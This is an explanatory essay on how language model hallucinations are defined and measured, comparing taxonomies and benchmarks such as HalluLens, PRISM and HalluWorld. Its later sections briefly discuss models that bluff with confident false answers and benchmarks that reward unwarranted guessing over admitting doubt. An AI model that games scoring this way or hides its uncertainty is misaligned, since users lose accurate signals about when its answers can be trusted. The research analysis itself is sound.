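# Context in the classification and measurement of language model hallucinations

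## Hallucination and the usual ways of sorting it

In research on language models, a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported when checked against a stated reference, which can be a document, a database, the real world or the state of a computer. In everyday use, people say "the chatbot made something up" without mentioning a reference. Leaving it out is often harmless, but in some cases whether a statement counts as a hallucination depends on which reference is used.

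*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives an example in which a user provides a text that dates Google's founding to 2001, and the model writes 1998. The model's date is correct but contradicts the text. Someone writing a company history would accept the answer, but someone who wanted an accurate summary of the text would not. The context of such a statement is all the information that bears on how to judge it, including the sources, the conversation, the user, the date, the field of work and the task. Anyone who classifies hallucinations, or reports how often a model produces them, has to decide how much of this context to take into account.

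The supplied text is the part of the context that the model is given, such as a document, search results or earlier turns of the conversation. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents and passes them to the model before it answers, so the supplied text changes with every question.

Evaluators usually split a long answer into claims, the smallest parts that can be true or false on their own. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about the Japanese Empress's flag, split into three claims: the flag has a chrysanthemum design, it has a white background, and it is square. The split left out a size comparison that was also in the sentence. The evaluator then compares each claim with the reference. The usual test is entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Google began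 in 1998" entails "Google began before 2000" but entails nothing about who founded it. Checking thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so many researchers use a model judge, a second language model prompted to label the first model's output.

### From garbled translations to any false statement

"Hallucination" was originally a positive term in computer vision. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), it meant filling in plausible detail, for instance when a program sharpens a blurry picture. Machine translation researchers then used it for a severe kind of failure. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt place hallucinations at the extreme end of translation errors. They study two forms, "detached" output that has nothing to do with the source sentence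 and "oscillatory" output that repeats itself. Readers can recognize some detached output as hallucination without a theory of references, as in the survey's example of a system that translates a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls into English that begins "Blood alone moves the wheel of history".

Summarisation made hallucinations harder to classify. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had four systems summarise each of 500 BBC articles in one sentence. They added the BBC journalist's own introductory sentence as a fifth summary of each article, making 2,500 pairs of article and summary. Three annotators per pair marked every stretch of the summary that the article did not support. They marked at least one such stretch in 73.1% to 79.3% of the machine summaries, depending on the system, and in 76.9%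 of the journalists' summaries.

The journalists had presumably added facts that they knew but the rest of the article left out, and the annotators were checking against the article alone. In a second round, the annotators could use Wikipedia and Google Search to find out whether the unsupported summaries were true. Over 90% of the material that the systems had added from outside the article was wrong. Some was right, though. For example, one system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never mentions the year. Maynez and colleagues favoured tolerating such additions when they are true, and noted that the field had no consensus on this.

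The same study helped to establish entailment as an automatic check for faithfulness. A classifier that estimated whether the article entailed the summary had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, while ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap, reached 0.20 at best. A correlation of 0.43 is only moderate, and a system can pass the check simply by copying a sentence from the article, because the article always entails its own sentences.

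When people began asking chatbots questions without attaching a document, there was often no source to check the answer against. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give this as the reason the word widened to cover factual errors. The wider sense is now common, but authors do not always notice when their categories don't fit it. For example, *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) defines hallucination as content inconsistent with reality, but then lists two types, deviation from the user's input and self-contradiction, that are not defined by comparison with reality.

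### Two divisions, and how they drift

Most later work uses one of two divisions. One, as Ji and colleagues define it, separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic hallucinations, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Their example is a news text reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Giving the year as 2021 in a summary would be an intrinsic hallucination. Adding a remark about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the text does not mention, would be an extrinsic one, though the remark may well be true.

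The other division is between faithfulness, which is an output's agreement with the supplied text, and factuality, which is its agreement with the real world. In the Google example, the answer "1998" is factual but unfaithful, and it is also intrinsic because it contradicts the text. The answer "2001" would have been faithful but factually wrong. If the text named no founders and the model had added that they were Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the addition would have been extrinsic and true.

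Hajji and colleagues use the example to criticize the division between faithfulness and factuality. They argue that it automatically treats a factually correct output as faithful. This does not fit the version by Huang and colleagues, who popularized the division for large language models. Their version has a separate type, "context inconsistency", for outputs that contradict the supplied text, such as a summary that moves the origin of the Nile from the Great Lakes region of central Africa to some mountain ranges. The Google answer would count as context inconsistency whether or not it was true. The criticism is fairer against people who run a single fact-check and call the result faithfulness.

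Authors use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" with different meanings, which causes trouble. Maynez and colleagues called a hallucination intrinsic if the model had misused material from the document. One system produced "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" from an article that mentions Khan and the office but does not confirm that he ever held it. They call this intrinsic, but by Ji and colleagues' wording it is extrinsic, because nothing in the article contradicts it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) mixes several senses. Its intrinsic errors contradict the input but also "arise from logical inconsistencies" inside the output, and its extrinsic errors are inconsistent with "training data or reality", which are two different references.

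| Source | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misrepresents material from the document | Adds material from outside the document |
| Ji and colleagues | Contradicts the source | The source neither supports nor contradicts it |
| Huang and colleagues | Conflicts with the source | Neither the source nor external knowledge bases can verify it |
| Bang and colleagues | Is inconsistent with the input | Is inconsistent with the training data |
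| Cossio | Contradicts the input, or is internally illogical | Is inconsistent with training data or reality |

The small addition by Huang and colleagues changes how some cases are classified. The correct "2016" in the election summary is extrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definition, but a reader can verify it in an encyclopedia, so it is not a hallucination under the wider wording. Even when the wording is fixed, the meaning of "the source" varies by task. Ji and colleagues point out that it is a text in summarisation, a table when a system describes data, the dialogue history in conversation, and world knowledge in question answering.

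### HalluLens and the training data as reference

Bang and colleagues' redefinition goes furthest, and others have followed it. They define hallucination as inconsistency with something the model had access to. A hallucination is intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input at the time of answering, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data. They treat factuality as a separate problem because judging it requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial.

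Two of their examples show how far this departs from everyday use. In the first, a model whose training ended in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By the end of 2024 this answer was false, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with what the model learned. In the second, a document says that the 2024 games took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but counts as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

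The authors recommend existing tests for intrinsic hallucination. They built three new tasks for extrinsic hallucination and ran 13 models from 2024 on them.

- **PreciseWikiQA** has 5,000 short questions, which a model generates afresh from Wikipedia pages so that nobody can train on them in advance. The answers should be somewhere in the training data. Among the questions that a model attempted, the share of wrong answers ran from 26.8% for Llama-3.1-405B to 85.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama model declined to answer 56.8% of the questions. GPT-4o declined only 4.1% and got 45.2% of its attempts wrong.
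- **LongWiki** has 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph. One model splits each response into claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages. The score combines the share of claims that Wikipedia supports with the number of supported claims, measured against a quota of 32, so that a very short answer cannot win. GPT-4o scored 75.8 and Mistral-7B, at the bottom, 46.1.
- **NonExistentRefusal** asks about things that do not exist: 8,000 names made by shuffling the words of real species and medicines, and 1,950 invented businesses, events and products. A model fails when it describes the thing as if it were real. On average over the two sets Llama-3.1-405B failed 6.9% of the time and Mistral-7B 86.4%.

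Model judges did the labelling. When the authors checked the judge on the short questions, it was right about correctness in 95.6% of cases.

The idea makes sense for developers, who can do more about a model that ignores what it learned than about facts that have changed since it was trained. But outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data, so the paper has to use Wikipedia in its place. Under the paper's definition, an answer is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, yet the short-answer task counts every answer that disagrees with the Wikipedia page as one. If a model faithfully repeats a mistaken newspaper story from its training data, the task counts the answer as a hallucination even though it is not one under the definition. How often this happens is unknown.

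Still, the distinction between the input and the training data seems to reflect a real difference. Hajji and colleagues, who adopt it and wrongly credit it to Ji and colleagues, compared methods for detecting hallucinations. Methods that sample several answers and measure how much their meanings disagree worked well on extrinsic cases but generally failed on intrinsic ones. A plausible explanation is that a model that misreads a document can misread it the same way each time, so its answers agree. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) used the same definitions to test 46 measures of a model's uncertainty on four datasets. They found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely with the setting and the model, and was often weak. A detector validated on one type of hallucination therefore may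 not work on the other.

### Sorting by relation, by content and by cause

Beyond the two-way divisions there are longer schemes, and they differ in what they sort by.

A popular classification sorts hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. *OnionEval* (2025), a benchmark for small models, credits it to a 2023 survey by Zhang and colleagues. Input-conflicting hallucinations depart from the user's request or the material that came with it, context-conflicting hallucinations contradict what the model said earlier, and fact-conflicting hallucinations contradict widely accepted facts. *Drowzee* (2024) illustrates the context-conflicting type with a model that mixes up two people during a conversation.

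The definition of "context-conflicting" also varies between papers. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) defines it as contradicting contextual information the user provided. Suppose a user mentions an allergy early in a long conversation, and the model, which has not mentioned the subject before, later writes that she has none. This error is context-conflicting under that definition, but it would have to be input-conflicting in *OnionEval*, because the model has not contradicted itself. Two teams using these definitions could carefully label the same transcripts and publish different counts for both types.

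Sorting hallucinations by relation is useful because each label specifies what the output is compared with. But one statement can relate to several references at once, in different ways. The Google answer conflicts with the input because it agrees with the facts, and the scheme has no rule for which relation should count.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations more finely, by what is wrong with the content. It keeps faithfulness and factuality at the top level and has 11 categories in five groups.

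| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Doing a different task; missing a requirement such as length or tone |
| Supplied text | Contradicting it; adding baseless information; leaving details out |
| The output itself | Contradictory statements or flawed reasoning; redundant or disjointed text |
| Contradicted facts | Recalling a fact wrongly; confusing or misinterpreting facts |
| Fabricated facts | Inventing an entity; inventing claims or quotes about a real one |

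GPT-4o planted errors of each type in correct outputs, which yielded about 90,000 examples for training a detector. For the test set, two annotators independently judged whether each planted error fitted its type and met the other criteria, and they agreed in 80.6% of cases. The annotators were the authors, working from their own definitions, so this figure is probably somewhat high. The test set has 2,248 samples, half of them free of hallucination. The best detector distinguished hallucinated outputs from sound ones 89.1% of the time and named the right category 83.1% of the time.

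The detector performed poorly on the two kinds of contradicted fact. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale to 100, was only 36 for wrongly recalled facts and 27 for misinterpreted ones. It often classified these errors as correct, which the researchers attribute to missing background knowledge. That makes sense, because detecting a wrong fact requires having the correct one, whereas a contradiction of the supplied text can be found by comparing the output with that text.

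The definitions also depend on context more than the list suggests. Unsupported information counts as baseless only in tasks that require strict adherence to the supplied text, and the categories for fabricated facts exempt creative fiction. Xu and colleagues went through their datasets by hand and decided which types could occur in which task. The detector learned from these decisions that the same invented detail is an error in a summary but expected in a short story.

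Sorting by cause is the newest approach. In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that most benchmarks score the final output without showing why the model failed. They distinguish four types of error. In a knowledge error, the model has stored incorrect or outdated information. In a missing-knowledge error, it never had the information. In a reasoning error, it has the facts but fails to combine them. In an instruction-following error, its knowledge and reasoning are adequate, but it breaks an explicit constraint. The benchmark has 9,448 items in 65 tasks, and each item is built to provoke one type of error. It was run on 24 models, the newest from around the end of 2025. The average rate across the four types ranged from 13.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 32.0% for Llama-3-8B.

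Their main finding is that remedies for one type of error tend to make others worse. They compared versions of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Training on worked mathematics problems lowered its error rate on mathematical reasoning from 95.0% to 89.1%, but raised knowledge errors from 43.2% to 67.0%, missing knowledge from 12.0% to 29.6% and instruction errors from 35.3% to 61.9%. The version that its developer had tuned to follow instructions did better on knowledge errors (38.6%) and slightly better on instructions, but no better on mathematics. This is one small model and one narrow training set, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to large commercial systems, but their direction is a reason not to treat hallucination as a single quantity that one fix can reduce.

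PRISM assigns causes to test items and does not trace individual failures inside the model, so a wrong answer to a "knowledge error" question counts as a knowledge error even if the model misread the question. It also calculates the hallucination rate as 100 minus the score, which makes the term very broad. For example, the benchmark includes 66 items under the heading "No Comma". If a model is told to avoid commas and uses one, its hallucination rate goes up, though it may have stated nothing false.

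Wu and colleagues' knowledge-error type conflicts directly with HalluLens. Wu and colleagues treat a model repeating an outdated fact from its training data as a central case of hallucination, whereas Bang and colleagues, in HalluLens, use it as the standard example of an error that is not a hallucination. Neither team is mistaken, because they check the model's output against different things.

Agnimo and colleagues write that assessing hallucination "first requires specifying the relevant source of evidence", and in all three approaches someone has specified it before the sorting begins, which does little harm within a benchmark. In a fact-conflicting test, the "widely accepted facts" are those the test's makers have accepted. Xu and colleagues decided for each task how strictly an output must follow its input, and Wu and colleagues set the expected answers.

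It does not carry over to the person with the text about Google. Sorting by relation makes "1998" input-conflicting. Sorting by content makes it a contradiction of the supplied text if the task was a summary, but it may be fine if the task was to answer a question about the company. Sorting by cause shows no fault in the model's memory or reasoning, and shows an instruction error only if the user told the model to keep to the text. The user, the company that deployed the model or whoever writes the test could choose the reference, but none of the schemes assigns that choice to anyone. A definition that did so would have to name the reference, the part of it that the model could see, and the source that takes precedence when two disagree.

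## Stating what counts as true, what the model can see and which source wins

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first circulated in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) propose a definition with three parts: a reference (what counts as true), a view (what the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source wins). They argue that every existing definition already relies on these parts, and that much of the confusion over the word arises because authors seldom state them.

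The paper opens with an example in which a model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher who studies question answering without source documents might not, because the answer is true.

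### From a reference to a label

The reference comes first. Liu and colleagues call it the reference world model, W. It has three components: the states the world can be in (S), the possible histories (H), such as instructions, dialogue or logs, and the rules for which states can go with which histories (R). In chess, a state is a position, a history is the list of moves that led to it, and the rules are the rules of chess. The name is a little confusing, because "world model" usually means an AI system's learned picture of its surroundings, which can be wrong, while W is the standard for judging that picture. W can be a simulator, a database, a program or, for a summary, the document being summarized.

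The view, V(W, x), is the part of W that the model can see when it receives the input x. The conflict policy, P, ranks sources that disagree, for instance by letting a database override the text in the prompt. An evaluator then breaks the output y into its claims, C(y), and applies a truth function T, which depends on W and P, to each claim c. T returns true, false or unknown. The condition for a hallucination is then:

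*y* hallucinates with respect to (*W*, *P*) if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one *c* in *C*(*y*).

One false claim is enough for an essay to be labeled a hallucination, so an essay with a single wrong date gets the same label as one that is entirely invented.

The condition for a hallucination does not include the view, V. In one of the paper's examples, a model with no documents names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The answer is a hallucination even though the view is empty. V can affect the label through the conflict policy, which ranks the sources inside the view, but it seems mainly useful for explaining errors. For example, a model that gets a date wrong despite having the right document has a different problem from one that never had the document.

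### The Holmes sentence in four settings

Liu and colleagues fill in W, V and P for other examples but not for Holmes. The rows below fill them in for Holmes and show how much the label can change. In every row, the model's sentence is "Sherlock Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address."

| Setting | W | V | P | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a story in which Holmes lives in Baker Street | The events of the story | The whole story | The story overrides everything else | Hallucination: the claim about the address is false |
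| Open question | Facts about the real world | Nothing, so the model relies on memory | Real-world facts override memory | No hallucination: both claims are true |
| RAG, where the search finds the story and an encyclopedia entry | The document collection and general knowledge | The two documents | Encyclopedias override fiction | No hallucination: both claims are true |
| The same RAG system | The same | The same | The top search result wins, and the story is on top | Hallucination: the claim about the address is false |
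| Fiction: a comic scene in a Baker Street letting agency | The user's premise, which leaves open whether Holmes exists | The user's request | The premise overrides real-world facts | No hallucination: both claims are unknown |

The two RAG rows differ only in P. If a benchmark described its documents in full but left out this rule, readers could not reproduce its labels.

The fiction row is sensitive to small changes in the request. If the user had asked for a scene in which Holmes lodges upstairs, the same sentence from the narrator would be false. If a character spoke the sentence, the character might be lying, and the evaluator would have to decide whether dialogue belongs in C(y).

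The open question, "Where does Holmes live?", also requires a decision about W. Most people who ask it want to hear "221B Baker Street". That answer is strictly false if W is the real world, but hardly anyone would call it a hallucination, because the person asking obviously means the stories. An evaluator therefore has to interpret the question before specifying W, and the definition gives no rule for doing so.

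### Why "unknown" is not "false"

In the fiction row, the sentence does not count as a hallucination because its claim is unknown. This departs from much earlier practice. Ji and colleagues' extrinsic hallucinations would be classed as unknown, so they would not be hallucinations under the new definition, although Liu and colleagues present it as covering the earlier definitions.

Liu and colleagues can recover the extrinsic type, but only through the rules in R. One of their examples is a model's summary of a news article about a company's earnings. The article reports that revenue missed analysts' expectations and that the chief executive blamed supply chain disruptions. The summary claims that revenue exceeded expectations and that the chief executive praised the company's strong performance. Liu and colleagues mark both claims as false. The article contradicts the first claim but not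 the second, since an executive can explain a shortfall and still praise the company. Labeling the second claim false depends on a rule in R that the article is a "complete and authoritative description of the events", which implies that anything missing from it did not happen.

That rule would make the correct "2016" in Maynez and colleagues' election summary a false claim, whereas without the rule the year is unknown. Whether an unsupported addition counts as a hallucination can thus depend on whether the list of assumptions includes the word "complete".

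People can easily lose track of the reference even when it is written down. In the paper's RAG example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the retrieved document says that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and the population is two million. Liu and colleagues label the claim about the capital false because the country is fictional, but they label the claim about the population unknown because nobody knows how many people live there in the fiction. They have judged the first claim against the real world and the second against the film. With a single reference, both claims would presumably get the same label.

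Other recent papers use different references. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, supplies a human-verified answer or summary for each item and counts content that this reference does not support as hallucination. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) studies a training method that limits what a model can reveal about individual records. Like *HalluLens*, it counts any claim that the training data does not support as a hallucination. The paper uses the term "finetuning hallucination" when a model gives a correct fact that is in its original training data but missing from the later, specialised data. This definition suits a study of what a model learns from new documents, but a user would see only a correct answer.

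Liu and colleagues want evaluators to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true". Their definition of hallucination excludes the second unless the model commits to something that can turn out wrong, such as a probability of 70%. A model could then avoid the label by adding "likely" to every sentence, and evaluators would need a separate measure to detect this.

### Wrong beliefs, wrong actions and bluffing

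The definition is also narrower than many in that it excludes mistakes that involve no false claim about W. In the paper's example of a hallucination, a user tells an agent, a model that can operate a web browser, to click the "Submit" button on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent says it will click "Submit" and issues the command. This is a hallucination because the action falsely implies that the button exists.

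Suppose instead that the agent describes both buttons correctly but presses "Confirm Payment" before filling in the card number. That would be a planning error, because its beliefs are right but its action is poor. If it described the form correctly and then left to read another page, it would have failed to follow the instruction. Under this scheme, the model in *PRISM* that used a forbidden comma did not hallucinate, although Wu and colleagues' rate counts it. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for program code. It classifies a call to a function that does not exist in a library as a hallucination, because the library is part of the facts, but excludes syntax errors, which only break the rules of the programming language.

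Liu and colleagues also want to exclude a third kind of failure, in which a model is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. Their formal definition can't do so because it depends only on the claims in the output. If a model bluffs with an invented birthday, the claim is false and the output counts as a hallucination, whatever the model's internal state. They seem to accept this later, when they write that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate through overconfident statements. The formal definition identifies false claims, not their cause. In the abstract, they attribute these claims to "inaccurate (internal) world modeling", but that is a hypothesis and probably not true of all of them.

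### HalluWorld: labels computed from a known world

If W is a computer program, software can work out which claims about it are true without human annotation. In May 2026, most of the same team used this idea to build *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with three kinds of world.

- **Gridworlds** are small maps of squares with walls, doors, keys and balls, and sometimes fire, floods or a river that carries objects along. There are 33 levels with 839 questions, and the simulator's own state provides the answers.
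- **Chess** has seven types of question, each asked about 50 positions. The positions come from real puzzles, followed by 14 random legal moves so that the model cannot rely on familiar games. A chess engine computes the answers.
- **Terminal sessions** are recordings of GPT-4o-mini attempting 110 software tasks on a Linux computer. The tested model reads up to 60,000 characters of this history and answers questions about it, 529 in all.

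The questions test whether a model can report what it currently observes, remember earlier observations, predict the effects of actions, recognise when the evidence is insufficient, or combine several of these. Chess has no questions about insufficient evidence because the position is always fully determined.

The terminal labels are less purely computed than the others, because only the scoring is mechanical. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and expected answers from the recorded commands and file changes, and rated which questions were answerable and hard enough to keep.

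The team tested 13 models in the gridworlds and the terminal, and 14 in chess. It ran some of them both with and without extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table gives the share of wrong answers for a selection of models. The chess figures come from the version with an accurate board and no other description of the position.

| Model | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal |
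|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GLM-5 | 14.3% | 56.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1% | 62.9% | 51.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 nearly matches GPT-5.5 in the gridworlds but is far behind it in chess, so a single hallucination rate for either model would depend heavily on the choice of world. The comparison between thinking models and others is not quite fair, because thinking models could use 16,000 tokens (word fragments) and the others only 256. The questions are also closed, such as how many blue balls are in view, so the rates measure wrong answers to test questions and may differ from how often a model makes false claims unprompted.

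### What changed when the view changed

The design lets the team keep a world fixed and change how the model sees it. The team presented gridworlds either as a list of objects or as a map drawn in text characters. All fifteen combinations of model and thinking setting did worse with the map. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.1% and GPT-4o-mini's from 18.8% to 39.5%. The comparison is not exact, because a few levels appeared only as lists. GPT-5.5's rate was 21.3% with a third format, which adds earlier observations, but the team used that format mostly on the harder levels, so little of the increase can safely be attributed to it.

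The definition doesn't account for presentation, because V is formally a set of states and histories, and the list and the map can convey the same set. But presentation clearly affects how often models go wrong, at least weaker ones, so a benchmark has to report the format of the view as well as its content for results to be comparable.

In the gridworlds, an agent should trust its own observations over written notices when the two conflict. *HalluWorld* concludes that models consistently trust written testimony over direct observation. Some models do seem to be misled by notices, but the results for the paper's main example are too mixed to support "consistently". That example is a level in which triggers have permanent effects and a notice board states the rule correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 42.0% of the time with the board and 28.4% without it, but of the fifteen combinations, eight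 did better with the board, five did worse and two did the same. On a version of the level where the board misstated the rule, nine did better than with the truthful board, possibly because that version also contained a correct annotation.

In chess, the team added a one-line description of the position with two pieces swapped, so that it contradicted the visible board. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% and o3's from 2.0% to 6.0%. Several weaker models improved. GLM-5's rate fell from 56.9% to 47.4%, almost entirely because it fell from 94% to 38% on questions that require a legal move after a long list of earlier ones. This is plausibly because a model that would otherwise have to reconstruct the position does better with a nearly correct description than with none. The team reports no results with a correct description, so we cannot separate the effect of the contradiction from that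 of the extra text.

In the terminal, GPT-5.5 got 23.1% of the questions about insufficient evidence wrong, against at most 2.8% in any other category. These questions account for about 24 of its 31 errors. In the gridworlds, its error rate on such questions was 0.1%. The team interprets the terminal figure as a failure to answer "cannot determine", which may be partly right, but the category does not measure abstention alone. In both of the example questions the team prints from this category, the expected answer is that the evidence contradicts a claim.

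The benchmark and the definition can also give different results on these questions. Suppose a gridworld has a sealed room that the agent never entered, and a model guesses correctly that there is a key inside. The simulator's state makes the claim true, so the model has not hallucinated under the formal condition. But if the expected answer is "can't determine", the benchmark counts the guess as an error. For such questions the evaluator is judging the model against what it could see, so V becomes part of the reference.

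### Hallucination as a failure to admit doubt

Many researchers think that the main problem is confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the best-known version of this argument. They first explain why a model makes errors after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to imitate a large body of text. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and test it on a half-and-half mix of valid statements and random errors. They then prove that:

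error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies, and pretraining tends to make it small. For birthdays the middle term is also small, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. A model that cannot distinguish right birthdays from wrong ones must therefore generate many wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur only once, a model that has only been pretrained is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

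Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They propose that each question should state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 9 points at t = 0.9. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns it an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is positive only if p is greater than t. The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), again says that hallucinations persist because scores reward unwarranted guessing.

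Liu and colleagues reply with the example of another web agent, whose internal picture of a page lacks the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it reports that it is unsure how to proceed. This avoids a false statement, but the payment still does not go through. Their point is true but doesn't really answer the objection, because Kalai and colleagues set out to explain false statements, and calibration removes the false statement in this example.

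The two accounts are more compatible than the exchange suggests. Kalai and colleagues' proof requires dividing possible outputs into valid ones and errors, which is the function of W and T. They mention that others define hallucination as output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Their bound covers that definition too, but only because they assume that the training data contains no errors. With ordinary web text, the two definitions would classify some outputs differently, and researchers would have to choose between them.

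In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as a wrong answer given without any expressed doubt. In their audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be distinguished, and 4 said their own work had done so.

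The researchers sort wrong answers by asking each question again in different words and with different settings. If the model ever answers correctly, they call the error a semantic illusion. If the model is always wrong and never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. If the model is always wrong but expresses doubt at least once, they call it uncertainty, which they don't count as hallucination. Averaged over two small models, 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were uncertainty. When the researchers added one variant with the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and uncertainty rose to 32%.

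The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, but the rule oddly excludes a confident wrong answer if the model would have admitted doubt under some other wording of the question. Kim and colleagues justify their definition by the danger of errors that come without a warning, yet a user who received this answer would have had no warning. Liu and colleagues' definition handles the case better because it applies to the answer the user received. Neither definition counts a plain "I don't know" as a hallucination.

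### Retrieval, and whether one definition is enough

Liu and colleagues only partly accept the view that hallucination comes from missing information and that better search will solve it. In their terms, retrieval enlarges V, what the model can see, which helps with facts that someone has written down. But a model can still misread a document or handle a conflict between sources badly. Retrieval also does little for questions that need inference, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

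The chess results support them. Three of the question types ask for a yes or no about a board the model can see, so there is nothing to retrieve. GPT-5.5 made no errors on these questions with thinking and was wrong 47.3% of the time without it, which is about as good as guessing. Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods on factual questions. Those that brought in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected, while the others corrected almost none. Retrieval is evidently the best of these remedies for facts that a model lacks, but it still left most of the errors uncorrected.

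The remaining objection is that the word "hallucination" covers too many things. Summaries, factual answers and agents each have their own tests and remedies, which developed without a shared definition. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. Liu and colleagues answer that a common structure lets researchers predict which remedies will carry over from one task to another. For example, they say that retrieval sharply reduces errors in factual question answering but barely helps when W is the state of a running program. The example is plausible, but they do not test it.

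A stronger argument for their scheme is that its conflict policy gives a rule for choosing between sources that disagree, and looser unified definitions can lack one. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls a response hallucinatory if the probability that it passes a check falls below a threshold. The check can use external knowledge, the input or both. For the user whose text dates Google's founding to 2001, checking against external knowledge and checking against the input give opposite results, and the formula has no term for deciding between them.

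### What a definition for any reference can settle

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no complete reference exists for open questions about the world, so they recommend a bounded one with a date, such as a particular snapshot of Wikipedia. An evaluator then measures agreement with that snapshot rather than truth itself. They also concede that policies for resolving conflicts between sources can be subjective, and that not every task has one correct ranking of them, so they ask evaluators to state which policy they chose.

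This makes the definition a good checklist. Liu and colleagues use it to compare existing benchmarks. They find that FavaBench keeps logs of the retrieved evidence, so its view can be inspected, while HaluEval's reference and view are poorly specified, which leaves some cases ambiguous. Such differences could explain why two benchmarks give different results for the same model, and a reader would not find them by comparing published rates.

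By itself, though, the definition settles very few cases. It excludes some things, such as a wrong action without a false claim, but otherwise someone can justify almost any label by picking a suitable W. Even unknown claims are no longer excluded if R includes the assumption that the source is complete. Two teams could both follow the definition correctly and label the Google answer in opposite ways. The reasons for preferring one label have to come from outside the definition, mainly from what the user needed the answer for.

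## Summaries that rest on outside knowledge

People who agree that a summary should be checked against its source document can still disagree about how much outside knowledge a reader may use. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give the example of a news article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. According to the article, he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and had six of them by 1986. A model's summary credits him with winning the Masters Tournament six times. Winners of the Masters receive a green jacket, so anyone who follows golf will read this as a paraphrase. Someone who doesn't know the custom would probably mark the sentence as unsupported.

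The sentence follows from the article only together with one common fact about golf. Under the unified definition, the sentence is unknown if W contains only the article, and true if W also contains general knowledge.

Here the outside knowledge helps a reader interpret something the article already reports. In Maynez and colleagues' election summary, it added a new fact, the year 2016. A user might well accept the first sentence and object to the second, although both are true and fail a strict check against the document.

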